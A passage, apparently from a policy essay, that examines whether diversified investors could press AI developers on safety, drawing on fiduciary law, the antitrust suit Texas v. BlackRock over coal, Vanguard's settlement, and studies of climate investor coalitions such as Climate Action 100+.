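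McRitchie, the shareholder advocate, challenged this in a lawsuit against the directors of Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI. He argued that they had obligations to diversified shareholders whose other investments Meta's conduct might harm. A Delaware court disagreed in 2024. Condon, in her ECGI lecture, thought the ruling left directors plenty of freedom, because courts rarely second-guess a well-informed business decision. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) likewise concludes that directors may consider what diversified investors want, but that the law doesn't require it. The court also outlined ways a company could require its directors to do so.

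In practice, then, the duty probably stops few safety measures. A board that delays a model can say that a disaster would bring lawsuits and ruin the company's reputation, and a court will usually accept this. The board would be in trouble if it admitted that the delay was bad for the company and good for everyone else. But this is when a universal owner's demands differ from an ordinary shareholder's. Investors would have to persuade the board, since they couldn't sue it for refusing.

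In *Fiduciary Deadlock*, Tallarita goes further. Fund managers owe duties to their investors, directors to their shareholders, and controlling shareholders to the minority. He argues that a demand to sacrifice one company for the portfolio puts these duties in conflict, and that the only way to resolve the conflict is to give up on such sacrifices. This seems too strong for precautions that sacrifice very little, but it is a serious obstacle to anything like a long pause.

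Trustees have more freedom than directors. Gosling says that a trustee's duty concerns returns on the portfolio as a whole, so sacrificing one holding's profits to raise another's is not a problem in itself. In most countries, though, a trustee can't give up returns for a social goal unless the members have asked for this. Trustees don't have to be right about the future, but they need a sincere and well-grounded belief that the demand will benefit members and that investors can get it met. A trustee with only a hunch about AI risk would struggle to show that they have such a belief.

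Condon points out that trustees must not favour members who retire soon over those who retire later, which may help the case that diversified owners will act. Many older members will have drawn most of their pensions before a slow-building danger causes harm, while a 25-year-old is exposed to it for decades. Trustees who considered only the next few years of AI profits would arguably neglect their younger members.

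### Investors may not know what to ask for

Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, law professors at Columbia and Tel Aviv, think big investors lack both the incentive and the skill for this work. In *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?* (2023), they argue that climate change affects everyone but that the remedies differ from company to company. If investors told every company to cut emissions by 10% a year, an oil company would have to pump less. An airline has no electric planes to switch to, so it would cancel flights, and some passengers would drive instead. Investors would need detailed knowledge of each business to set sensible targets, and index managers lack that knowledge.

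Activist hedge funds study individual companies closely, but Goshen and Hamdani expect them not to push for safety across many companies, because a fund with a few large holdings gains nothing from making the rest of the market safer.

This objection is more serious for AI than for climate. Goshen and Hamdani chose emissions as a favourable case for investors because emissions can at least be counted. AI safety has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon. Investors could require every developer to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research, but a developer could meet the requirement by relabelling work it was already doing. An outsider can check whether a company ran a test for dangerous abilities, but needs expertise to judge whether the test was any good. Condon said in her lecture that banks and investment firms don't employ specialists in hydrology or extreme weather, even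 after years of talking about climate risk. There is little reason to expect them to hire people who understand frontier models any faster.

Few shareholders can check a company's accounts, so they rely on independent auditors. Investors who can't test AI models themselves could similarly ask developers to give outside experts access to the models and let those experts publish their findings. Investors would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

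Goshen and Hamdani conclude that stewardship is a "very poor substitute" for environmental regulation. A law can bind private companies as well as listed ones, and it doesn't depend on the goodwill of fund managers. Tallarita adds that relying on index funds could do harm, because voters who believe investors are handling the problem may be less willing to accept painful rules. In response to an early draft of Tallarita's article, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine wrote that if politicians won't act, BlackRock will probably do something anyway. Tallarita agreed that politicians and investors both have a role but thought people should expect little from investors.

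This danger is speculative, because nobody has shown that investor campaigns weaken support for regulation. The advantage of a law over a shareholder vote is much clearer, and it suggests a different use of investors' power. Goshen and Hamdani first proposed that big investors use their lobbying skills to address climate change. In their 2025 published version, they suggest that investors make sure companies' lobbying matches their public promises. An AI developer that publicly supports safety rules should not be paying lobbyists to defeat them. Investors can ask for this without understanding how a model works, and if a good law passes, it also binds the developers that investors can't reach.

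### Whether owners would prefer speed

The sceptics' arguments so far explain why owners might do nothing, but owners might also push against safety. In late 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla together made up about a third of the S&P 500. Not all of them train frontier models, but Nvidia sells the chips, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet own parts of Anthropic. Someone with an ordinary US index fund therefore has a large financial stake in AI, including in developers whose shares the fund can't vote.

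Under the portfolio formula, costly demands become harder to justify as AI companies' weight in the portfolio grows. In the earlier example, where developers make up 10% of the market, longer testing breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.7 percentage points. If all seven companies count as developers, they make up a third of the market, and the testing has to lower the chance by 3.3 points. That share overstates developers' weight, since Apple mostly sells phones and a world index fund holds less of all seven.

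Trustees and managers also have to explain their results every year. Goshen and Hamdani note that oil and gas shares rose 57% in 2022 while the S&P 500 fell 19%, which hurt any fund that had sold them. A fund that pressed developers to slow down during an AI boom would face similar complaints about its returns, and would have no visible result to report even if it helped prevent a catastrophe.

But a fund with a third of its money in these companies has more to lose if one of them causes a disaster. Governments might halt releases by all the developers, and customers might stop trusting any of them. If the catastrophe in the example also wiped out the seven companies, the testing would only have to lower its chance by 1.25 percentage points. So heavy exposure to AI gives owners a reason to oppose long delays, but also to want precautions against an accident that would bring down the whole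 industry.

### What evidence would decide it

Voting records could show whether owners behave as the universal-owner theory predicts. If they do, funds with little money in AI should support costly safety proposals more often than funds with a lot, and pension funds that vote their own shares should support them more often than asset managers do. If a manager votes all its funds the same way and usually sides with the board, Bebchuk and Hirst's explanation fits better. The test has to use costly proposals, because an investor who cared only about the developer's value might also vote for a cheap one.

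Share prices could help researchers measure the harm. After a serious AI-assisted cyberattack, they could compare the developer's losses with those of the rest of the market. If the developer lost little and other companies lost a lot, universal owners would be paying for its carelessness. Researchers could also study how the market responds when a developer delays a model for safety reasons. If most other companies' shares fell too, investors would seem to value faster AI more than the protection the delay offers.

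The waterbed problem is easier to study. When one developer delays a release or tightens its safeguards, its rivals' sales over the next few months would show how many customers leave and where they go. The fewer customers who switch to less careful companies, the more investors can achieve by pressing developers one at a time.

A large pension fund could also publish its own estimate of how much a particular safety demand would cost its AI holdings and save its other holdings. Critics would attack the numbers, but trustees would have more than a hunch to rely on. None of this would show that developers give way when investors press them. To test that, researchers would have to compare companies that investors pressed with similar companies that they left alone, and the climate coalitions have the longest record to work from.

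## The case that joint investor demands are unlawful collusion

While the sceptics think investors have too little power over companies, other critics think they have too much. They argue that investors who own shares in competing companies and jointly ask them to produce less are acting as a cartel, a group of competitors that limits supply to keep prices up. They also say that elected governments, not fund managers, should decide how much coal a country burns. The argument arose in response to climate campaigns, but critics could use it just as well against pension funds that asked every AI developer to slow down.

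### The "climate cartel"

The Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee made the best-known version of this argument in *Climate Control* (2024). Its staff reviewed 272,294 documents, some obtained by subpoena, before publishing the report.

The argument starts from what signatories of Climate Action 100+ agree to ask of companies, above all that they cut their emissions. A company that sells fossil fuels can't cut the emissions from its product much without selling less of it, and if many companies sell less, prices rise. So the signatories have agreed to something that makes fuel more expensive for consumers. The majority's staff thought it irrelevant that the signatories did this to protect the climate.

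Some of the evidence comes from the coalition's own papers, including one on aviation that discussed capping air travel at 2019 levels and cutting total flights by 12%. Other evidence is weaker. The staff cited the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, for the claim that the "cartel" wants Americans to eat about half as much beef. They also quoted an email that compared Climate Action 100+ to a navy in a world war, which shows enthusiasm but not an agreement to restrict anything. A second staff report in December 2024, *Sustainability Shakedown*, made a similar case about the 2021 board contest at ExxonMobil, which the SEC also examined.

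The majority also objected to investors making policy. Its staff accused them of imposing net zero emissions on the public through company boards, when Congress has never required American companies to reach that goal. The staff also objected to investors asking companies to change their lobbying, and called these requests muzzling, but Goshen and Hamdani thought lobbying was a good subject for investors to raise.

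This complaint has some merit, because fund managers vote with other people's savings, and many of those people would vote differently. But a company can refuse a shareholder's request, and Congress can pass a law that overrides it.

### What the Democrats answered

The House Judiciary Committee's Democratic staff replied the same day in *Unsustainable and Unoriginal* (2024), arguing mainly that members of the climate initiatives had not agreed to anything binding. Members decided for themselves what to do, several had said on joining that they would keep full control over their clients' money, and some left during the investigation.

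The voting record supports the Democrats here. BlackRock, then the largest member of Climate Action 100+, opposed all four of the flagged resolutions that Majority Action studied, so the coalition did not act much like a cartel. The majority's staff claimed that the coalition pressured reluctant managers through their clients, but if it did, BlackRock's votes suggest that the pressure didn't work very well.

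The Democrats also pointed out that US oil and gas production was at a record high. This is good evidence against a successful conspiracy to reduce that production, but it is irrelevant to claims about coal.

They also argued, less convincingly, that it would be irrational for asset managers to conspire against oil and gas companies in which they own large stakes. That is true of a conspiracy to ruin the companies. But if all the companies in an industry produce less and charge more, their owners may profit greatly, so large stakes could equally be a motive to conspire.

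House Judiciary Committee Democrats also said that investors who keep their shares and argue with management are not boycotting anyone, since a boycott means refusing to do business. They added that courts have long protected expression, such as lobbying for a climate law, from antitrust claims, and they put shareholder votes in the same category. It is less clear that a court would protect a vote meant to change how much a company produces.

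The Democrats accused the majority of copying its theory from the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank with oil and gas funding that had published a plan for such lawsuits in 2021. The theory's origin doesn't settle whether it is right. Within six months, a group of states was arguing it in court.

### What the law forbids

The states relied on two federal laws. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must show that the defendants made an agreement that restrained trade in a particular market. Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints.

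If rival coal companies agree to dig less coal, a court will hold the agreement illegal "per se", meaning without studying the market. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", examining how the market works and whether the agreement harms competition. An agreement among investors to press coal companies doesn't clearly fall under the per se rule, because the investors don't produce coal themselves.

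Section 7 of the Clayton Act (1914) forbids acquiring shares in a company if the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition", and it also covers how the owner votes or otherwise uses the shares afterwards. It doesn't require an agreement, so a single large investor could violate it. The word "may" lets a plaintiff sue over probable harm before any has happened.

Index funds normally rely on an exemption in section 7 for anyone who buys shares solely as an investment. The exemption also requires that they not use the shares to reduce competition or to try to. A fund that bought a company's shares only because the company was in the index can therefore lose the exemption years later because of how it votes.

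Good intentions are no defence under either law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be shoddy and would endanger the public. The Court held that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The ruling is awkward for advocates of a joint AI pause, who often argue that competition makes developers careless.

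Safety can still be relevant under the rule of reason, because courts treat lower quality as a harm to consumers, along with higher prices and lower output. Investors could argue that better testing gives an AI developer's customers a more reliable product. They would find it harder to defend a demand that raises prices for customers mainly to protect other people, and the universal owner's calculation is largely about losses to those other people.

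### Whether common owners weaken competition

Before the climate dispute, economists were asking whether common ownership, in which investors hold large stakes in several competitors, reduces competition even when the investors run no campaign. The reasoning relies on the same calculation as universal ownership.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that airline A could cut its fares, earn an extra $10 million and take $15 million of profit away from airline B. Someone who owns only A wants the cut. Someone who owns equal shares of both loses money from it. If A's managers give each dollar of B's profit a weight of κ compared with a dollar of their own, they will cut fares only when

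10 > κ × 15

that is, when κ is below about 0.67. For a universal owner, the rest of the portfolio here is a rival airline, and the "harm" is cheaper tickets.

Economists usually measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. A route split evenly between two airlines scores 50² + 50², or 5,000, while a monopoly scores 10,000. To allow for common ownership, economists add κ × 50 × 50 for each of the two airlines. The score rises to 7,500 if κ is 0.5 and to 10,000 if κ is 1, as if one company ran both airlines.

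José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu applied this measure to US airline routes in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They found that fares rose on routes where common ownership rose, and estimated that common ownership made tickets about 3% to 7% more expensive. Fares and ownership might move together for some other reason, so they also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large asset manager. The purchase changed who owned the airlines for reasons that had little to do with airlines, and they still found that fares rose with common ownership.

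Their critics object that the measure mixes ownership with market shares, which change along with fares for many ordinary reasons. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone separated the two in a 2022 paper, *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, and found that the link with fares came from the market shares, not the ownership stakes. The link also depended on how much control one assumes shareholders had while an airline was bankrupt, as several large US airlines were during the years studied.

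It is also unclear how an index manager with so little staff time for each company would get an airline to raise its fares. Defenders of the theory reply that owners can have this effect just by not pushing executives to compete, for example by approving pay that depends little on the company's performance.

The airline dispute is still unresolved, but the critics' argument should give investor coalitions little reassurance. The critics say a mechanism is missing, and investors supply one when they send the same request to every company in an industry.

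### The coal lawsuit

Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in November 2024, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to reduce coal supply. The states asked for damages and court orders that could include making the firms sell shares, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.* An amended complaint in January 2025 brought the number of states to 13.

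The three firms owned shares in nine listed coal producers. Together they held between 25% and 34% of seven of them, and BlackRock was the largest or second-largest shareholder in all nine. All three firms had joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, whose members aimed for net zero emissions across everything they managed. BlackRock and State Street had also joined Climate Action 100+, but Vanguard never did. The states alleged that the firms then used votes and meetings to press coal companies to produce less.

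As evidence of harm, the states compared 2019 with 2022. The price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose 25.5%, yet the listed companies producing it cut their output by 19.2%. In the southern Powder River Basin, a major coalfield, the price rose 21.2% and the listed companies' output fell 18.2%. Private companies there, which the three firms couldn't press as shareholders, raised their output by 6.1%.

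The contrast between listed and private companies is probably the states' best evidence, and Tröger's waterbed model predicts it when investors can press only some of the producers. If the states are right, the firms made coal more expensive and shifted some business to private rivals of the companies they pressed, which is bad for both the climate and consumers.

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which both enforce federal antitrust law, filed a statement of interest supporting the states. According to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), their main argument was that section 1 applies fully to coordinated ESG restraints. They also argued that section 7 can apply to an owner with enough shares to influence a company, even without controlling it. But they accepted that asset managers may talk to directors about good governance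 and oversight. They objected to owners of competing companies discouraging those companies from competing, at consumers' expense.

The securities industry took the firms' side. SIFMA's *State of Texas, et al. v. BlackRock, et. al* (2025) framed the issue as whether a passive investor could violate section 7 just by owning shares in competitors, as every index fund does.

### What the judge took as signs of agreement

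Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case go ahead on August 1, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) decides only whether the states' factual allegations, which a judge must assume are true at this stage, plausibly describe a violation of the law. The ruling does not establish what the three firms did or why coal output fell.

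Even with that assumption, Kernodle called the alleged conspiracy "a close call". The states had no direct evidence of a conspiracy, such as a recording of the firms making a deal. They argued that joining the climate initiatives was itself an agreement. Kernodle disagreed, because a signatory makes a promise to the public and not necessarily to the other signatories.

He relied instead on circumstantial evidence, starting with how similarly the firms had behaved. BlackRock and Vanguard joined the asset managers' initiative on the same day, and State Street joined a few weeks later. All three made public statements about climate goals. BlackRock and State Street voted against directors of coal companies, citing poor climate disclosure, and Vanguard met the management of at least four of the companies.

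Rivals often behave alike for their own reasons, so courts look for "plus factors", which are further facts that point to an agreement. Kernodle identified three:

- The firms had a moral motive, because they wanted to fight climate change.
- They had a financial motive, because they had billions of dollars in coal companies, which allegedly made large profits when prices soared in 2022.
- They allegedly agreed to press the companies to disclose information about their future production.

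None of this is strong evidence of a secret deal. An initiative that announces new members in batches would produce the same joining dates. Thousands of institutions that had no contact with each other also wanted to fight climate change. The financial motive looks especially weak for an index fund, since it also owns factories and data centres, which pay more for electricity when coal prices rise.

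Kernodle declined to apply the automatic rule against cartels because the states accused investors of pressing companies in another industry, and both sides accepted that the claim was the first of its kind. He instead applied the rule of reason, under which the alleged higher prices and lower output were enough to let the claim continue.

The section 7 claim didn't depend on any agreement. To show that minority shareholders can have too much influence, Kernodle cited a 1957 Supreme Court case in which the chemical company du Pont owned 23% of General Motors. He noted that the three firms held a larger combined stake in seven of the nine coal companies. The comparison is a little strained, because du Pont was a single owner and was also trying to sell paint and fabric to General Motors.

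The firms argued that the exemption for passive investors protected them. Kernodle replied that an investor who uses shares to reduce output isn't passive, even if it never seeks control. In response to the securities industry's worry, he wrote that the states were challenging how the firms had allegedly used their shares in competitors, not their ownership of those shares. As far as he knew, no court had decided whether owning stakes in competitors could ever break section 7.

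He dismissed only three of the 21 counts, one under a Louisiana consumer protection law and two under a Nebraska one, because those laws don't cover the sale of securities. The states' own antitrust claims survived, as did other consumer protection claims against BlackRock, which had allegedly marketed some funds as free of ESG strategies while using those funds' votes to pursue ESG goals.

Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) stressed that the judge had not found a conspiracy at either climate initiative. The FTC's chairman, however, called the ruling a "huge win" for President Trump's energy policy, according to MLex (2025). The law professor Victor Flatt said in Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Victor Flatt examines BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street coal antitrust case* (2025) that the decision doesn't prove wrongdoing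 but gives investors a reason to be careful about joint work on emissions.

### What the states would still have to prove

At trial, the states would need to show that the firms agreed to press coal companies and that this caused the fall in output. Causation may be harder to prove. Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* reports BlackRock's defence that power stations had been buying less coal for years. ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025) quotes BlackRock as calling it an "absurd theory" that coal companies had conspired with their shareholders to produce less.

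The change in coal output by 2022 depends heavily on the starting year. Output collapsed in 2020, when Covid lockdowns cut demand for electricity, so a comparison that starts then shows output rising in the two coal markets. The states start in 2019 because they regard it as the last normal year. Kernodle accepted this as plausible and left the dispute for later.

The long decline of coal would explain falling output, but not why listed companies failed to take advantage of high prices while private ones did. The listed companies might have had older mines or fewer workers, or might have doubted that high prices would last. An economist could test these explanations by comparing listed and private mines with similar costs, and could also check whether output fell most at the companies where the three firms owned most and pressed hardest. The second check seems worthwhile because the firms'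 stakes varied. According to the complaint, the three held about 8% and 11% of two of the companies and at least a quarter of each of the others.

### Coal, AI and the limits of the comparison

The coal case concerns a climate target that a coal company can hardly meet without producing less coal. An AI developer could meet many safety demands without selling less. For example, if investors ask it to protect its models from theft, it can do so and sell as much as before.

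A joint demand that every developer delay its next model looks much more like the coal case. Customers would get less for a time, and existing models might stay expensive for longer. Investors could reply that customers benefit from safer products, and they might win, but only after an expensive lawsuit over the facts.

Most demands for disclosure are probably harmless, but some could help competitors coordinate. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas also let the states pursue a separate claim about information. The states alleged that the firms wanted coal companies to publish the emissions from customers burning their coal. Competitors could use those figures to work out how much coal each company planned to dig, and then hold back their own production. An AI developer that published its safety test results would reveal little about its plans, but if all the developers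 published their release dates and planned computing capacity, each could see how fast the others planned to move.

A pension fund with half a percent of a company has far less influence than du Pont had, so section 7 is mainly a problem for the largest managers. Section 1 can apply to smaller investors who agree to act together, though a plaintiff would have trouble showing that a few small holders had harmed a whole market.

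### What Vanguard agreed to

Vanguard settled its part of the case in February 2026. In its *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with 13 state attorneys general, it agreed to pay them $29.5 million and accepted limits on how it deals with companies. It denied wrongdoing, and the agreement is not an admission of any. Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026) quotes Vanguard as saying that settling "allows us to put this distraction behind us".

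The payment is small for a firm of Vanguard's size, but it would have covered more than four and a half years of stewardship spending at the 2019 level that Bebchuk and Hirst estimated. A payment like this gives an index manager one more reason not to press companies.

The agreement bars Vanguard and its US subsidiaries for five years from taking part in any organisation that campaigns for specific output or emissions targets, or that requires climate commitments from its members. It names Climate Action 100+, Ceres and the asset managers' initiative as examples, and it also required Vanguard to leave the PRI. A coalition campaigning for a cap on the computing power used to train AI models might count as seeking an output target, although the parties were obviously thinking about coal. The PRI has been encouraging investors to work on AI, so the coal dispute has also taken Vanguard out of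 a network where investors are doing that work.

Other restrictions apply to how Vanguard's US funds deal with US companies. Vanguard may not try to direct a company's strategy or operations, which seems to rule out asking a developer to delay a model. It also may not nominate directors, file shareholder proposals, or pressure a company by selling shares or threatening to.

The agreement also bars Vanguard from using its votes to bargain, though it can still vote against a director. Before any meeting, Vanguard has to tell the company that its support for a director doesn't depend on the company acting on anything they discuss, and that Vanguard can't reveal how it will vote.

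Vanguard may continue to raise corporate governance, board oversight of risk, and SEC-required disclosures of material risks with a company if it thinks this will increase that company's value. For example, it could ask Microsoft's board who is responsible for AI risk. But it would have to justify the question by Microsoft's own long-term value, so it couldn't rely on the universal-owner argument, which is about the value of an investor's other holdings.

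The Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Secures Industry-Changing Agreement from Vanguard* (2026) presents the deal as a historic victory and claims that Vanguard's offer to give investors voting choice is an industry first. Ropes & Gray's *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026) disputes that it is a first, because Vanguard was already expanding voting choice and its rivals had similar programmes. The law firm thinks most of the terms match normal practice and the deal's real aim was to ban Vanguard from joining coalitions. It thinks this ban might have violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and association if Vanguard hadn't accepted it voluntarily.

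The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) argues that in the settlement Vanguard abandoned the best ways of getting companies to protect people and the environment. Vanguard hadn't used those methods much, however, since it rarely opposed directors. The settlement will matter more if other states use it as a model for demands on more active asset managers.

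Vanguard also agreed to help the states with their case against the other two firms. It must hand over documents from 2020 to 2024, including its communications with the climate initiatives, and provide up to three current or former employees for questioning under oath. These documents and testimony are an obvious place to look for direct evidence of an agreement, if any exists.

### BlackRock and State Street

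BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case, and in March 2026 they asked the court to dismiss claims on behalf of people who had bought electricity, arguing that these buyers were too far removed from the coal market. The states opposed the request in April, and Law360 reported that the two firms were still pressing their argument in May. If they won on this point, the case would shrink considerably, but the accusation of a conspiracy over coal would remain.

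The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thinks the firms have a strong case, because cheap renewable energy explains the decline of coal better than membership in a climate initiative does. If the firms lose at trial, the center expects them to win on appeal by arguing that the First Amendment protects investors who act on their beliefs. Judges haven't yet tested that prediction, and the Supreme Court has sometimes refused to treat economic pressure as protected speech. In 1990, it ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until Washington, D.C. raised their pay.

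The case may end for political reasons before the courts decide it. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that BlackRock has repaired its relations with Texas Republicans, partly by investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them. In November 2026 the state elected a Democratic attorney general, Nathan Johnson (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*). *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office* (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Johnson intends to review all the lawsuits of his Republican predecessor, Ken Paxton, and has signalled that he won't continue some of the more controversial ones. But the other 12 states could carry on without Texas.

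## Whether Climate Action 100+ and the banking alliance changed conduct

The record so far mostly supports the sceptics, who expect shareholder pressure to achieve very little, though investors did better with some demands than with others. The evidence includes the 2025 results of Climate Action 100+, which had pressed companies for almost eight years by then, and economists' comparisons of millions of loans by members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance and by other banks. Supporters of investor coalitions think the pressure makes companies cleaner, and the states suing over coal think it made coal scarcer.

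### The coalition's own scorecard

Climate Action 100+'s *Net Zero Company Benchmark 2025 Results* (2025) grades 164 focus companies. Three outside research groups do the grading. Under each heading, a company can meet all of the criteria, some of them or none:

| Heading | Meets all | Meets some | Meets none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambition of net zero by 2050 | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| Long-term emissions targets | 38% | 43% | 20% |
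| Medium-term emissions targets | 21% | 64% | 15% |
| Short-term emissions targets | 10% | 40% | 51% |
| Climate disclosure | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| Climate governance | 3% | 91% | 6% |
| Strategy for cutting emissions | 3% | 66% | 31% |
| Capital spending | 4% | 50% | 46% |
| Past emissions cuts | 9% | 72% | 19% |

Companies did best on disclosure and long-term promises. Almost all have told investors that the board oversees climate risk. About 80% have set a target for a year between 2036 and 2050, but only 41% have a short-term target, slightly fewer than a year earlier.

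Far fewer companies, only 8%, had set out a plan for reaching their medium- and long-term targets, although that was twice the previous year's share. Nearly half met none of the criteria on capital spending, which matters because a steelmaker that doesn't pay for new furnaces will keep polluting regardless of its target.

Over three years, 69% of the companies reduced the total emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But this measure leaves out the fuel that customers burn, which accounts for most of an oil company's emissions. The graders could assess emissions per unit of output at 118 companies. Of these, 67% had reduced them, but only 32% were reducing them fast enough to fit a 1.5°C path for their industry.

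The coalition's success stories follow the same pattern. In June 2023 investors asked the Italian utility Enel for a timetable for closing each of its coal plants, and Enel published one in its next sustainability report. The German utility RWE closed six units burning lignite, a dirty form of coal, in 2024. But in March 2025 it cut its planned investment through 2030 by €10 billion (22%), blaming uncertain policy, particularly in the United States. Climate Action 100+ describes both the closures and the cut in its account of RWE, and acknowledges that large gaps remain on capital spending.

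The campaign group ShareAction accused the coalition of failing to make meaningful progress in getting the largest emitters to cut emissions, BusinessGreen reported. It also warned that the coalition risked greenwashing, or making members look greener than they are. Climate Action 100+ replied that it was pushing climate issues into the corporate mainstream. The scorecard partly supports both sides. Boards do now discuss climate change and publish targets, but the coalition also asked companies to cut emissions, so its reply doesn't really answer the complaint. In April 2026 Climate Action 100+ revised the benchmark to strengthen its assessment of companies' total emissions.

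### Separating the coalition from everything else

These figures don't measure what the coalition itself achieved, because companies that nobody pressed were changing too. The London School of Economics (LSE) tracked the targets of more than 550 companies in 12 industries and found that the share with long-term targets in line with 1.5°C has risen from 9% to 30% since 2020.

Governments and markets were pushing companies in the same direction as the investors. Europe charged power stations and factories for their carbon emissions, renewable energy became cheaper, and regulators demanded more disclosure. RWE had agreed with the German government in 2022 to stop burning coal by 2030, so its investors deserve little credit for the closures.

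The coalition started with the biggest emitters, which were the most likely to attract regulators and protesters anyway. If those companies improved faster than others, the coalition might have had nothing to do with it.

Economists address part of this problem with a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, the share of focus companies with a 2050 target rises from 20% to 80%, while the share among similar companies outside the coalition's list rises from 20% to 65%. The focus companies gained 60 percentage points and the others gained 45, so the method credits the campaign with the difference of 15 points. The method works if both groups would have changed equally without the campaign, which nobody can observe directly.

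*Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2025) applied this method to Climate Action 100+, using data on companies' climate disclosures, targets and carbon intensity (emissions per unit of output). The paper found no evidence that the coalition had improved disclosure or reduced emissions. It found an effect only on targets, and only among companies that investors had chosen at their discretion, not those that the organisers had selected by ranking emissions.

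Short-term targets were about the same whether or not the coalition had pressed a company. IPE reported that the focus companies had set more targets than other companies for 2035, and that the gap was larger for 2050. Hastreiter warns that companies may be leaving most of their cuts until late in the period. An executive who sets a target for 2050 will probably have retired before anyone can check whether the company met it.

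The result for hand-picked companies has two possible explanations. Investors may have known which managers would listen, in which case a coalition should let its members choose which companies to press. Or they may have picked companies that were about to set climate targets anyway, in which case the campaign achieved even less than it seems. The companies selected by emissions are a fairer test because nobody chose them for being easy to persuade, and Hastreiter found no effect among them.

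He also found that the coalition had no more influence where its members owned more of the company. According to IPE, a combined stake of 20% had little more effect than one of 10%. This counts against the idea that investors gain power by combining their holdings. However, the members didn't vote together, so their combined stake may be a poor measure of the pressure on a company.

Hastreiter looked for spillovers from the coalition's campaign to companies outside the list and found none. If the campaign had changed attitudes across whole industries, the comparison companies would have improved too, and the method would have missed that benefit.

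Even the targets may have achieved little. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) compared companies that had committed to net zero with similar companies that had not, using differences in when they committed. They found little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts, or of broad changes in how companies govern climate issues. Power stations and steelworks last for decades, so some of the cuts may still come. Most companies have at least not dropped their targets. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* found that 92% of the governments and companies it follows had kept the same or a similar target status over the year, although new target-setting had stalled.

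### Joint campaigns with better results

An older set of campaigns looks more successful. *Coordinated Engagements* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2021) examines 31 projects that the PRI, an investor network, launched between 2007 and 2015. The projects involved 224 investment organisations and 960 listed companies in 63 countries, on subjects from corruption to carbon disclosure. Each engagement involved 26 investors on average and usually lasted about two years.

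The PRI recorded outcomes for 1,077 of these engagements, of which 52.7% succeeded. The same economists had earlier studied a single investor, whose environmental and social engagements succeeded 45.2% of the time when it worked with others and 2.8% of the time when it worked alone. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of working together, because investors may find it easier to recruit partners for requests that a company is likely to accept.

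Projects seemed to do much better with lead investors. Roughly half had lead investors supported by a larger group, and the rest gave everyone equal responsibility. Having leaders raised the success rate by 23% to 31%, after allowing for differences between companies and between investor groups. Leaders did best when they came from the company's own country, presumably because they understood the company better. The PRI decided which projects would have leaders, so the keenest investors couldn't choose that structure for themselves. But nearly all the projects with leaders came later, when companies may have become more willing to listen. The economists tested several such explanations and thought them unlikely.

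Climate Action 100+ also uses lead investors, yet Hastreiter found little effect. One reason is that the two studies measured different things. Many PRI projects scored a company before and after the engagement and counted any increase as a success. Companies outside the projects may have raised their scores too, as the wider improvement in climate targets suggests. A company could also raise its score by adopting a new policy or publishing a fuller report, which costs much less than closing a power station.

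Dimson and colleagues also found that companies pressed by groups of investors that had a leader became more profitable. Their annual share returns, adjusted for the market, rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points over the first two years. Companies in projects without leaders showed no significant change. If the engagements caused these gains, they benefited the companies' own shareholders, so the study provides little evidence about demands that cost a company money to protect the rest of the portfolio.

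Managers who took part in successful engagements later attracted more money from clients, and those with experience of leading engagements attracted still more. This weakens Bebchuk and Hirst's argument that managers have little to gain from stewardship, but only for campaigns that produce a visible success.

Evidence on the largest managers is mixed. In *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions around the World* (2021), José Azar, Miguel Duro and colleagues found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street concentrated their engagement on large companies with high emissions. Companies in which the three owned more tended to emit less in later years, especially once the managers had made public commitments on such issues. This is the most encouraging result for those who hope index funds will protect the climate, but it is an association, and companies with many index-fund owners may also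 face more pressure from regulators and the public.

Derrien, Garel and colleagues (2025) found in *Climate Risk Engagements* that BlackRock's climate engagements mostly target companies with large carbon footprints and a lot to lose from the move away from fossil fuels.

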